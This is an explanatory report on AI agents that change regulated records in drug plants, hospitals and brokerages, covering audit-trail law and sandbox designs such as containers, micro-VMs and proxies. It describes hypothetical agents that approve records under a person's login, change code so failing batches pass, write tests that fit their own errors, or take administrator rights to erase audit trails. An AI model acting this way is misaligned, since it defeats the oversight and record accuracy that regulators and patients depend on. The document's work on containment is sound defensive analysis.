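# Sandboxing and Human Approval for AI Agents That Change Regulated Records

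## What is a regulated record system, and how can an AI agent change it?

A regulated record is one that a law or regulator requires an organisation to make, protect or keep. Drug plants keep batch records, which document how workers made each lot of a medicine. Hospitals keep patient charts, and brokerages keep books of their trades and customer balances. In the United States, Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 under the Securities Exchange Act govern brokerage recordkeeping (Walter Saurack, *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, 2026). Inspectors, courts and clinicians use regulated records to work out what happened, sometimes years later, when the people involved are no longer available to ask.

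Most of these records are now kept in software, often in more than one copy. The system that holds the official copy is called the system of record. In a plant, this may be the program that guides operators through a batch and stores their entries. It is usually the electronic health record in a hospital and the main ledger in a brokerage. If an analyst exports part of the ledger to a spreadsheet, a mistake in that copy does not change the official ledger unless someone loads the spreadsheet back in.

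An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with little step-by-step direction. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and ordinary software executes, such as a request to fetch the weights for step 12 of a batch, enter a blood pressure in a chart, or move a trade to another account. Agents exist or are in development for all three kinds of organisation. In *Building AI agents for drug manufacturing*, Hegde and Jha describe agents from their consultancy, ZS, that automate batch review. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Oracle sells hospitals an agent for nurses that makes discrete chart entries at the bedside. Saurack reports that Goldman Sachs is working with the AI company Anthropic on agents for trade accounting.

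Agents work in a loop. In the version described in *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), the agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant information from memory, proposes an action, passes the proposal through checks and then executes it. For records, the checking step matters most because it is the last chance to stop a bad edit. Automatic checks catch errors of form more easily than errors of fact. A simple format check will reject the word "high" where a potassium result should be a number, but it will accept 6.1 when the laboratory measured 4.1.

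How an agent connects to a record system also affects what it can change. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Epic, the largest vendor of hospital record software, plans to let outside agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. Epic has not specified which functions it will expose. At the session where Epic announced the plan, Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health objected that "MCP is just an API", meaning a set of requests that one program accepts from another, so an agent using it can reach only what the vendor has opened up. He added that software that operates the screens as a human user does can sometimes reach more. An agent with access to the database or the source code could reach further still.

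### From creation to disposal

A batch record begins when an operator weighs an ingredient and enters the weight, the time and her name. An agent can copy the reading from the balance into the record. In a hospital, a similar tool listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Epic's version leaves the draft for the clinician to review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). This draft is a staged change, a proposed edit that stays outside the system of record until someone checks and accepts it.

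Suppose the operator typed 12.5 kilograms and the balance printed 15.2. A proper correction adds the right figure, with a reason, a name and a time, and leaves the wrong one readable. Agents are well suited to finding such mismatches, but correcting them properly is harder because the most common tools for changing data, database updates and file saves, replace the old value unless the system is designed to keep it.

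Before the plant can sell the lot, its quality unit, the department responsible for product quality, must review and approve the record. Physicians similarly sign notes, and brokerage supervisors sign off on accounts. An agent can summarise the record for the reviewer and flag anything that looks odd. If it works under the reviewer's login, it may also be able to press the approve button, and the record will then show an approval that no person gave.

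The organisation must then keep the record for a retention period set by law, which Saurack puts at three years or more for most brokerage business records. During this time, archives move between systems and file formats go out of date. An agent that converts old files can preserve every figure but lose the time stamps, or the link between a result and its correction.

An organisation disposes of a record when its retention period has ended and no lawsuit or investigation requires the organisation to keep it. An agent that clears storage could delete a record too early. An agent that deletes nothing itself could still cause early deletion by editing the date or category the system uses to calculate when deletion is due.

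### Changing an entry and changing the software

In all of these examples except the file conversion, the agent edits data by changing, adding or removing an entry. An agent can also edit the software that stores or calculates entries, and the consequences of those edits spread differently.

An agent can make regulated records wrong without editing any entry, by changing the code that produces them. Suppose a laboratory program reports tablet strength to one decimal place, and the lower limit is 95.0 percent of the labelled dose. A result of 94.6 fails. An agent told to tidy the reporting code makes the program round to whole numbers, so 94.6 becomes 95 and passes. A reviewer who checks the history of that result will find no edit, yet later borderline batches may also pass when they should fail. Finding the batches released in the meantime is much harder than restoring the old code. The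 agent could also damage the code that writes the history of changes, and then even edits to data might leave no trace.

Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, draws a similar distinction in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* among the agents those brokers are trying out. His six types include software development agents, which write, test and debug code, and process automation agents, which carry out business workflows across several systems. Process automation agents mostly edit data. Xu puts writes and software deployments in one high-risk class because they are hard to reverse. He contrasts them with read-only queries, which an agent can run with little deliberation.

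Some documents sit between the two. A master production record is the template from which a plant makes the record for each batch. It has the form of data but acts more like a program, because an omission in it recurs in every batch. In the warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs for failing to review the specifications, procedures and master production or control records it had used AI agents to create. The firm had also shipped drugs without process validation, which shows that a process reliably yields a good product. It told the investigators that it had not known of this requirement because the agent never mentioned it.

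### How far deployment has gone

Finance appears to be furthest along. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey that included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Of the responding firms, 52 percent were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29 percent piloting it and 23 percent at a more mature stage. Among traditional institutions, 45 percent were actively adopting it. When all types of AI are counted, 79 percent of firms were at least piloting it for process automation and 75 percent for software engineering. Software engineering was also the most mature use, fully deployed at 42 percent of firms. Both kinds of edit are therefore relevant to finance, though the figures for all types of AI do not separate agents from simpler coding assistants.

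Surveys like this count the firms that have a project, not the share of each firm's records that agents touch. Ruppert, who sees brokers from the regulator's side, writes only of "early practical deployment". Still, some of the work clearly reaches official records. In a Capgemini survey reported by Banking Dive, three in five banks use agents for loan processing and customer onboarding, which would be hard to do without writing to customer files.

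Adoption is lower in health care, and the most common uses are more modest. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* found in late 2025 that 19 percent of US respondents' organisations had implemented agentic AI and another 51 percent were at the proof-of-concept stage. The sample includes hospitals, insurers and technology firms, and adoption is highest among the technology firms, so the figure for hospitals may well be lower. Tools that draft notes from a conversation are far more common. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that run Epic have adopted them, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026).

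Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes the agents at one of its customers, Advocate Health, as autonomous, but the agents in these early deployments read records more than they write to them. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) says the pharmacy agent summarises a patient's history for a pharmacist verifying an order, and ECU Health's two agents summarise charts for transfers and discharge planning. Advocate's infusion agents go further and automate parts of scheduling and of messages to patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic expects the platform behind these agents, which lets hospitals build their own without writing code, to be widely available in 2027.

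Drug manufacturing trails both. Many drugmakers are still testing AI in pilot programmes, according to GlobalData findings reported by Pharma Manufacturing in mid-2026. The engineering society ISPE says up to 80 percent of AI initiatives fail. KPMG's *AI in action for life sciences* (2026) shows agent adoption rising from 11 percent to 54 percent in the year to early 2026, but that covers the whole life sciences sector, and a company whose research department runs an agent may have none in its factories.

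Regulation partly explains the caution. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), IFPMA, the industry's international trade body, describes generative AI as a tool for drafting reports and summaries to support trained staff. It also objects that a draft European rule, Annex 22, would exclude generative AI from high-risk manufacturing uses. Purolea, a small firm, still handed its master records to an agent. Surveys of large companies would not have found this case.

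### Record integrity

Record integrity means that a record is complete and accurate, and that every change to it can be traced. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, requires data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA), as set out in MHRA Inspectorate's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015). Hospitals and brokerages follow differently worded rules, but these five qualities are a convenient test for their records too. The errors below are invented examples of ones an agent could easily make.

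| Quality | Meaning | An agent error that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who or what produced the entry | The agent works in a nurse's open session, and the chart names her for a value she never entered |
| Legible | A reader can understand the entry and follow the order of events for as long as the record exists | The agent condenses six notes about a fault into one smooth paragraph, and nobody can tell what came first |
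| Contemporaneous | The entry dates from the moment of the event | The agent fills in four missed temperature checks at the end of a shift and stamps them an hour apart |
| Original | The first capture survives, or a true copy of it | The agent retypes an instrument's output into a table and deletes the instrument's file |
| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | The agent reads 5.0 milligrams as 50 |

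The originator of an entry can be a person or a computer system, according to Pharmastate Academy's *Data Integrity*, a training page. An agent's entry can therefore be "attributable" if it truthfully names the agent, but not if it gives the nurse's name, even if the value is right.

The longer list, ALCOA+, adds that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Regulatory Sourcebook* (2020) quotes these four qualities from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a network of national inspectorates. A complete record includes the failed test as well as the repeat that passed. Consistent entries follow a logical sequence. An enduring record lasts through its years in storage, and an available one stays accessible to inspectors during that time. An agent that cleans up data threatens completeness most, because it could delete failed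 runs and duplicates as clutter.

### Four controls and a conflict

Organisations limit agents mainly in four ways. One is the sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. For example, a developer might give the agent a copy of the laboratory program and some made-up results, with no connection to the live system.

A scoped credential is a key or token that permits only named actions on named data, usually for a limited time. For example, it could let an infusion-scheduling agent write appointments for a single clinic until six o'clock, without access to anything else in the chart.

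Human approval is an identified person's decision to allow a proposed action. For example, a clinician approves a drafted note by reading and signing it.

An audit trail is a protected, time-stamped account of who or what created, changed or deleted a record. It lets someone find a bad edit later and see what it replaced, but it does not prevent the edit.

These controls come from two traditions with different aims. Engineers who confine agents prefer disposable environments and reversible mistakes. If the agent wrecks its sandbox, they replace it, and if a bad change gets out, they restore the last good backup. Record law, by contrast, favours permanence and a named person who is responsible.

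Suppose an agent enters a potassium result of 6.1 instead of 4.1 at nine o'clock, a doctor sees it at ten and orders treatment for high potassium, and the hospital discovers the error at eleven. Restoring the backup from before nine would remove the false number, but it would also remove the doctor's order, every entry other staff made in those two hours, and the only explanation of why the patient received the drug. An engineer would consider the system restored, but the hospital would have lost part of a chart it had a duty to keep.

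Responsibility raises a similar problem, since a record may have to name its author for years, while the agent that wrote it may exist for only a few minutes. The bank BNY has tried to give its agents lasting identities. Saurack reports that the bank's 134 "digital employees" have their own logins, and that each has a human manager responsible for training and quality control. An investigator can therefore trace an entry to a person, though that person may never have seen it.

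## What must a change to a regulated record preserve?

Most record rules now in force predate AI agents, and they apply to a record no matter who or what edits it. A drug plant has the same duties when an agent changes a recorded weight as when a technician does. But the duties vary by industry, including whether anyone may replace a value at all, and that determines how an agent can correct its own mistakes.

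### US drugs and medical devices

FDA's general rule on electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1997. It sets the conditions under which FDA accepts an electronic record in place of a paper one. Other regulations, which FDA calls predicate rules, determine what records a firm must keep. For example, the drug manufacturing rules in Part 211 require firms to keep batch records.

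Section 11.10 covers closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records also control access to the system. As of June 2026, paragraph (a) of eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the government's online text, requires validation. This means showing that the system is accurate and reliable, performs consistently as intended, and lets people recognise an invalid or altered record.

Paragraph (d) limits system access to authorised individuals, while paragraph (g) requires authority checks on whether an individual may take a particular action, such as altering or signing a record. A technician with a valid login can therefore be blocked from changing a recorded weight once her supervisor has signed the record. Both paragraphs refer to individuals, which an agent is not, and Part 11 does not settle whether a firm can authorise the agent itself or must treat it as a tool of an authorised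 person. Either way, checking the agent's login would not be enough, because paragraph (g) applies to each action.

Paragraph (e) bears most directly on edits. The system must have a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records the date and time when anyone creates, modifies or deletes a record. The word "independently" suggests that an agent's own summary of its work would not count. Changes must not "obscure previously recorded information." The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let FDA read and copy it.

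Gabriel Buta, writing on ISPE's blog, calls preserving the original value one of the most under-implemented requirements in the field. He finds that many teams think they have met it once they log who changed what and when. Suppose an operator typed 12.5 kilograms when the balance printed 15.2, and an agent later corrected the record. The log might show that the agent changed the weight at 14:02, but if the system kept no copy of the 12.5, the change has obscured the original entry.

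Paragraph (e) does not mention a reason for the change or expressly require the operator's name. Predicate rules fill some of these gaps. For example, Part 211 requires batch records to identify the people who perform and check each significant manufacturing step.

FDA does not enforce all of section 11.10. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), FDA announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it would not take action over breaches of Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copies for inspectors. Companies had complained that broad readings of Part 11 raised costs and discouraged new technology without much benefit to public health. FDA still enforces the requirements for access limits, authority checks, trained staff and electronic signatures.

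This has limited benefit for a firm because FDA still enforces the predicate rules. Part 211 requires controls over computers so that only authorised personnel change master production records or other records. If a predicate rule requires corrections to leave the earlier entry readable, that requirement also still applies. For everything else, FDA recommends a documented risk assessment, and it considers audit trails particularly appropriate where users create, modify or delete regulated records in normal operation, as a record-editing agent does.

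FDA presented its enforcement discretion as temporary while it re-examined Part 11. More than twenty years later, paragraph (e) is still in the regulation. FDA issued new Part 11 guidance in October 2024, but it concerns clinical investigations, according to Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* (2024). A manufacturer that gave an agent write access without an audit trail would be relying on a nonbinding policy from 2003 and could still violate the predicate rules.

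An agent can also bring records under Part 11 that were previously outside it. If a plant prints its batch records and works from the paper, FDA would generally not apply Part 11 to the computer that produced the printout. But if staff also rely on the electronic version for regulated work, FDA may treat that version as the record. A plant that has always worked from paper could therefore bring its electronic files under Part 11 by giving them to an agent to review.

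### EU drug manufacturing

Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems in drug plants. The current version, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), recommends only that manufacturers give "consideration", based on a risk assessment, to building in an audit trail of all GMP-relevant changes and deletions. Manufacturers should also document the reason for each change or deletion, which Part 11 does not expressly require, and review the audit trails regularly.

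The 2011 text restricts system access to authorised persons and requires a record whenever someone grants, changes or cancels an authorisation. Systems that manage data should record who enters, changes, confirms or deletes it, with the date and time. The text does not separate administrators from ordinary users.

*Content of an Audit Trail / Must an Audit Trail be printable?* explains that German inspectorates already expect an audit trail to show both the original value and the changed one, which is more than the mild wording suggests. They base this on Annex 11 together with Chapter 4 of the same guide, on documentation, which requires the original information to stay readable after an alteration.

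The revision that regulators put out for comment in July 2025, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, turns these expectations into detailed text. PIC/S is the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, which is revising the annex jointly with the EU. Under the draft, a system in which users can create, modify or delete data should have an audit trail that captures:

- the user who made the change, and the user's role if he or she has more than one;
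- the old value and the new one;
- the date and time, at the moment of the event;
- the reason, which the system should prompt the user to give.

The audit trail should stay switched on, and no user should be able to edit it. If the system allows changes to the trail's settings or the clock, only an administrator who takes no part in GMP work should be able to make them, and the trail should record them. Someone who did not do the work should review the trail, normally before the plant releases the batch.

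The draft also states that all users should have unique, personal accounts, and it treats a shared account as a violation of data integrity unless the account is read-only. For segregation of duties, people involved in GMP activities should not have administrative privileges, because someone who both produces results and controls the system can alter a bad result and then alter the evidence.

The draft leaves a gap for agents because it requires the audit trail to log "all manual user interactions", and a change that an agent makes through a software interface is not really manual. The glossary defines an audit trail more broadly, as a record that lets someone reconstruct how an electronic record was created, modified or deleted, and an inspector could reasonably apply that definition to an agent. But a vendor who read the clause literally could build a system that logs every keystroke by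 a technician and none of an agent's actions. The companion draft on AI, Annex 22, would avoid part of the problem by keeping large language models out of critical GMP uses.

No notice of adoption had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2011 text still applied. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that regulators had received many comments on the drafts. According to GMP Publishing's *EMA*, the European Medicines Agency's inspectors were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026. That date may not mean adoption, since EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* describes the target for another chapter of the guide as providing the Commission with a final text. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reported that Annex 22, which regulators are revising in parallel,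 was still a consultation draft.

### US brokers

Brokers now have a choice in how they store electronic records, but until 2023, Rule 17a-4(f) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required them to use a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The industry calls this WORM, for "write once, read many". The rule dates from 1997, when the typical medium was an optical disk, but the SEC later accepted software that blocks overwriting and erasure for the whole retention period.

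WORM storage worked poorly as a system of record. Brokers ran their business on constantly changing ledgers and sent static snapshots to a separate WORM archive, according to the SEC's explanation of the amendments in the Federal Register (2022). Examiners seldom used the archive because the live system was easier to search, but they turned to it when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

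The amendments, with a compliance date of May 2023, kept WORM and added an audit-trail alternative. SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) requires the trail to include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, the identity of the individual "if applicable", and any other information needed to re-create the original record. A broker can use WORM for some records and an audit trail for others.

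Suppose an agent moves a trade of 1,000 shares from account A to account B after the broker has stored the day's record. With WORM, the stored record still shows account A, and the broker adds a new record showing account B. With the audit-trail option, the live ledger can show account B, as long as the system can produce the version with account A on request. Neither option prevents an error made before the record is final, so if the agent picks the wrong account at noon and nobody notices, the WORM archive will store the wrong account that evening.

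Some trade groups wanted a looser standard that required only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted a specific outcome it could test. An examiner can choose a changed record and ask the firm to produce the original, but it is harder to test whether a firm's controls are "appropriate".

The words "if applicable" came from a commenter who pointed out that the actor is often an automated process rather than a person. The SEC agreed and stated that the date-and-time requirement covers both automated and human actions. This rule therefore fits agents best of those discussed here, although it requires little information about them. The trail must include an agent's edit with its date and time, but the rule does not expressly require the trail to name the agent or the person who set it to work.

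The SEC also said that the audit trail need only cover final records. A broker must keep a blotter, which is a daily list of its trades and cash movements, and the data behind it may change throughout the day. The broker does not need an audit trail of each intermediate version unless another part of the rules requires it to keep that version. An agent can therefore revise a reconciliation in a working area, and the firm must preserve the original from the point when the result becomes its record.

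### US hospitals

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects electronic patient information. Its technical requirements, in 45 CFR 164.312, are much less detailed than the drug and brokerage rules about what an edit must preserve.

However, they more readily accept software as an actor. A hospital must limit access to "persons or software programs" to which it has granted access rights, so an agent can hold its own rights. The hospital must also assign each user a unique name or number to identify and track them. An agent working in a nurse's open session would defeat that purpose.

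The audit controls requirement calls for mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing patient information, but it does not specify what the record must contain. A log showing that an account opened and saved a chart at 9:02 might satisfy its wording, even if nobody could recover the value that the account replaced.

The integrity requirement says that a hospital must have policies and procedures to protect patient information from improper alteration or destruction. Under the rule, data have integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed them without permission. Drug regulators understand record integrity more broadly. If a hospital authorises an agent to enter laboratory results and it enters 6.1 instead of 4.1, the entry is wrong but not unauthorised. The rule also calls for electronic means of confirming that nobody has tampered with the data. This specification is "addressable",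 so a hospital can use an equivalent measure, or none, if it documents why the specification is not reasonable and appropriate in its case.

Section 164.312 does not prohibit overwriting, but other rules limit how a hospital can amend a record. Medicare's *Program Integrity Manual* instructs the contractors who review claims to disregard amendments that do not show their date and author or do not clearly identify all the original content. When a hospital accepts a patient's request to amend a record, HIPAA's Privacy Rule requires it at a minimum to identify the affected records and append or link the amendment. Both rules imply that the original stays available alongside the correction. A hospital therefore has good reason to build agents that preserve the original when they correct a record, both to get paid and to be able to defend its care later.

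### When the agent edits the software

The clauses on overwriting do not help much when an agent changes code, so drug and device regulators rely on validation and change control. Validation produces documented evidence that a system does what its users need. Change control is the procedure for assessing, testing and approving a modification. Both are needed because validation evidence describes a particular version of the system, and an edit may make that evidence out of date.

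The 2011 Annex 11 requires a controlled, defined procedure for any change to a computerised system, including its configuration. The draft also covers changes to hardware, platforms and operating systems, and it requires new validation for any significant change that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs. An agent could rewrite a thousand lines that control screen colours with little consequence, but the agent in the earlier example might have changed only one character to round tablet strengths to whole numbers.

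Change control should catch that edit. The written requirements are that the system reports strength to one decimal place and fails anything below 95.0 percent. The plant assesses the change and finds that the new code affects whether batches pass, so it must test the code before use. The draft calls for boundary testing, which uses values close to the limit, so a tester would enter 94.9 and expect the system to fail the batch. The new code rounds 94.9 to 95 and passes it, so the test fails and the plant doesn't put the code into use. Testing only 90 and 99 would miss the error, because the new code gives the right result for both.

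Who writes the tests matters, because an agent that misunderstands the limit may write code that accepts 94.6 and then a test that expects 94.6 to pass. PIC/S would reduce this risk by requiring each test to trace back to a written requirement, so that the expected answer comes from the specification, not the code. The 2011 text already requires documented assessments of whether automated testing tools are adequate, which arguably covers an agent that writes or runs tests.

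Change control is also harder because an agent could produce as many changes to a laboratory system in a morning as a human programmer might submit in a month. The 2011 annex puts change control in its section on the operational phase, so a plant can reasonably let an agent experiment on a separate copy and apply change control to the version it intends to install. The draft's periodic reviews should then consider the combined effect of multiple changes and look for undocumented ones, for example by comparing the system's actual configuration with the approved one.

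In the United States, FDA's discretion covers the validation clause in Part 11 but not validation duties in the predicate rules. Since February 2026, device makers have followed a quality regulation that incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which requires them to validate the software they use in production and quality work before its first use and, as appropriate, after changes. The amount of testing can vary with the risk. In 2003, FDA said validation would not be important for a word processor used only to write procedures. Its Computer Software Assurance guidance, which IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* dates to September 2025, develops this risk-based approach for device makers' production and quality software.

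The brokerage and hospital rules discussed here impose no comparable duty to revalidate. Under Rule 17a-4(f), a broker's recordkeeping system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, so an agent that breaks this function puts the firm in breach whether or not anyone tested the change. HIPAA requires hospitals to evaluate their safeguards periodically, including when operational changes affect the security of patient information. Checks under either provision could miss a rounding error in a calculation if the system stores the wrong result exactly as calculated.

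### Undo and administrator rights

"Undo" can mean several operations with different legal consequences. The simplest is to discard a proposal before it reaches the system of record. The SEC's treatment of drafts allows this for brokers, but drug laboratories have less freedom to do it. FDA's 2018 guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* objects to holding data in temporary memory where someone could manipulate it before the system makes a permanent record. An agent can discard its own suggestion for correcting a test result, but it should not discard an unsaved instrument reading because of its value and take another.

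Once an entry is official, the safest way to undo it is to add a new one. In the potassium case, the chart would keep the 6.1 from nine o'clock, marked as an error, and add the 4.1 at eleven, with the reason for the correction and the identity of whoever made it. The doctor's order at ten would then still make sense to a later reader. This works under all the rules above, including WORM, which leaves the original untouched in storage.

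Restoring a backup is riskier because many systems keep the audit trail in the same database as the records. Returning the database to its state at nine o'clock therefore also deletes the trail of everything since. That would breach Part 11's requirement to keep the trail as long as the record, and a broker using the audit-trail option could lose the ability to re-create original records. Under the draft Annex 11, plants should keep and test backups, but no user may edit the trail. An organisation can meet both aims by restoring the backup to a separate copy, reading the correct value there and entering it in the live system as an ordinary correction. If a disaster forces a full restoration, the organisation needs a copy of the trail from another source.

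A drug plant that reinstalls an old version of its software has to treat the rollback as another controlled change, and each result that the faulty version produced may also need its own correction.

Administrator rights threaten the audit trail because an administrator can often switch off logging, change the clock or write directly to the database behind the application. Under the draft Annex 11, an agent that enters or reviews batch data could not also hold these rights. FDA's 2018 guidance recommends that administrators be independent of the people responsible for a record's content. The 2011 annex does not require this separation, though it does require defined responsibilities and appropriate levels of access.

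Splitting the work between two agents may not be enough. If one enters data and the other administers the system, but both run on a server where either can read the other's password, either could do both jobs despite having separate accounts. This would fall short of the draft, which expects passwords to be confidential and protected from all other users. A plant that splits the work would therefore have to prevent the agent entering data from obtaining the administrator agent's rights.

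The brokerage and hospital rules do not expressly prohibit an agent from being an administrator. But a broker would fail the SEC's test if the agent could erase both a record and the trail needed to re-create it. WORM storage offers stronger protection, but only if the agent cannot change the settings that block deletion. Under HIPAA, a hospital could grant an agent administrator rights if it gives the agent its own identity and records its activity. If the agent can delete that record, the hospital will struggle to show that it meets the audit controls requirement.

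An agent that can change and install the audit-trail code has much the same power as an administrator, even without an administrator account. The draft Annex 11 lists audit trails among the functions that validation should focus on. After any edit to this code, a useful test is to change a dummy record and check that the old value is still there.

The table compares the rules on edits to entries. "Overwrite" here means replacing the value that users see.

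| Regime | May an agent overwrite an entry? | What must survive? | Who must be identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 11, US drugs and devices | Yes, if the earlier information stays readable | The earlier information and the time of each change, though FDA relies mainly on predicate rules to enforce this | The authorised individual; predicate rules may require names for particular steps |
| Annex 11 (2011), EU drugs | Yes, if the original stays readable, as Chapter 4 requires | A record of GMP-relevant changes, where the risk assessment calls for one, and the reasons for them | The operator who enters, changes, confirms or deletes data |
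| Draft Annex 11 (2025), not yet adopted | Yes, until the process ends and the data become protected from change | Old and new values, time and reason, in a trail that no user can edit | The user, through a unique personal account, and the user's role where there are several |
| Rule 17a-4(f), WORM option, US brokers | No; the broker adds a new record | The stored record, unaltered, for its retention period | The WORM option adds no requirement of its own |
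| Rule 17a-4(f), audit-trail option, US brokers | Yes, if the system can re-create the original | Every modification and deletion, with its time | The individual, "if applicable" |
| HIPAA Security Rule, US hospitals | The rule does not prohibit it, but Medicare's reviewers expect to see the original | A record of system activity, with no set contents | Each user, through a unique name or number |

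## What does a sandbox confine, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox lets an agent work where most of its mistakes cannot reach the official record. Suppose a drug plant asks an agent to repair the laboratory program that reports tablet strength. The agent has to read and edit the code, install a testing library and run the tests. It may issue hundreds of commands that nobody reads beforehand. The sandbox limits what those commands can reach, whether the agent makes a careless mistake or follows malicious instructions hidden in a file.

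### Files, connections and processes

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another computer or start a second program. The simplest sandboxes make the kernel block some of these actions.

The software that launches the agent sets which folders the agent may read and which it may change, and the kernel enforces those limits. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can by default read files but write only inside the project's workspace. If the agent tries to overwrite a batch record in another folder, the kernel blocks the write and the command fails. But the agent might be able to read a patient list that a developer once exported to the same laptop, unless someone has blocked that folder.

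The sandbox blocks all outbound network connections except one to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of approved addresses (an allowlist) before forwarding traffic. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. An agent with an open network connection could send out any file it can read, and an agent with free access to files could loosen the limits on its own network access.

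The kernel applies the same limits to every program that a command starts, because a single test script may launch a dozen others. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that also caps memory, processor time and the number of running programs, so a runaway test is less likely to disrupt other work on the machine.

A product with a sandbox may still run much of the agent outside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. The sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, commands run without it unless someone has set Claude Code to exit instead. An organisation that relies on this sandbox to protect regulated data would need to change both defaults. To confine the file tools too, it would have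 to run the whole agent inside a larger sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine.

### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

With operating-system rules like these, the agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host (the computer that runs the sandbox) and share its kernel. A container also uses the host's kernel, but it gives the commands their own set of files and hides the host's other programs from them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Micro-VMs are virtual machines with most of the simulated hardware removed so that they start quickly.

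Containers share a kernel, which is a weakness because the kernel enforces their limits. Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box* that a kernel flaw affecting one container affects them all. Malicious code in a micro-VM would first have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a micro-VM sandbox for Apple computers, treats containers as the weaker option but leaves open how micro-VMs compare with operating-system rules such as Apple's Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the kind of attack.

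A tool called gVisor offers a compromise for containers by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the agent and the host's kernel. The startup times in the table are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng.

| Mechanism | What the agent shares with the host | Startup time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (bubblewrap) | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | 30 milliseconds | Staff must adjust the rules for tools that need more access |
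| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The kernel | 300 milliseconds | Staff must build and update an image, the package of files the container starts from |
| Container with gVisor | The kernel, but only through gVisor's own | 200 milliseconds | File access is slower, and some software may not work |
| Micro-VM (Firecracker) | The hardware, through the virtual machine software | 100 milliseconds | The host must support virtualisation, and its security software cannot see inside |

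In these figures, the micro-VM starts faster than either container, so stronger isolation does not always mean a slower start. Startup time matters most when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute, each in a new sandbox. In longer jobs, the language model usually accounts for more of the delay. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design that runs a health technology company's nine agents under gVisor. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. It also slowed sequential file reading by 20 to 40 percent, which made little difference to the company's agents but could matter for a job that searches years of archived batch records.

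Poor visibility into the sandbox may be a bigger problem for regulated organisations. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, and customers' security teams found that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A hospital that put patient data in such a machine would still have to record activity there to comply with HIPAA.

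### One tool call

In Tracekit Box, Ghosh's open-source sandbox, every outbound connection passes through a checkpoint on the host. Suppose the plant's agent is working on a copy of the laboratory program in one of the sandbox's micro-VMs, and it calls a tool to install a testing library and run the tests.

1. The tool call starts a program inside the micro-VM. Tracekit Box does not check this command, because it relies on the virtual machine to contain the effects.
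2. The program requests the library from a public website. The micro-VM has no network card, so the request goes through a fixed channel to a proxy on the host.
3. A separate program that the agent cannot reach decides whether to allow the connection, and it signs a record of the decision. If the site is not on the allowlist, the connection also waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The proxy refuses private network addresses, such as those of the plant's internal systems, even if they are on the allowlist.
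4. The library arrives and the tests run. Any changes to the code go onto a separate layer of the disk, so the original copy stays intact underneath.
5. The agent reads the test results and chooses its next step.

If the agent deletes half the code, the plant can throw away the changed layer and start again. If the repair works, the edits leave the sandbox as a list of changes, and the host accepts or rejects each file before changing the plant's own code.

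Ghosh's early version passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one confirming that the micro-VM had no network connection of its own. But Ghosh notes that the sandbox controls "who the agent may talk to, not what it says". This is a minor limitation when an agent repairs a copy of a program, but a serious one when it edits live records.

### When the sandbox permits a connection to live records

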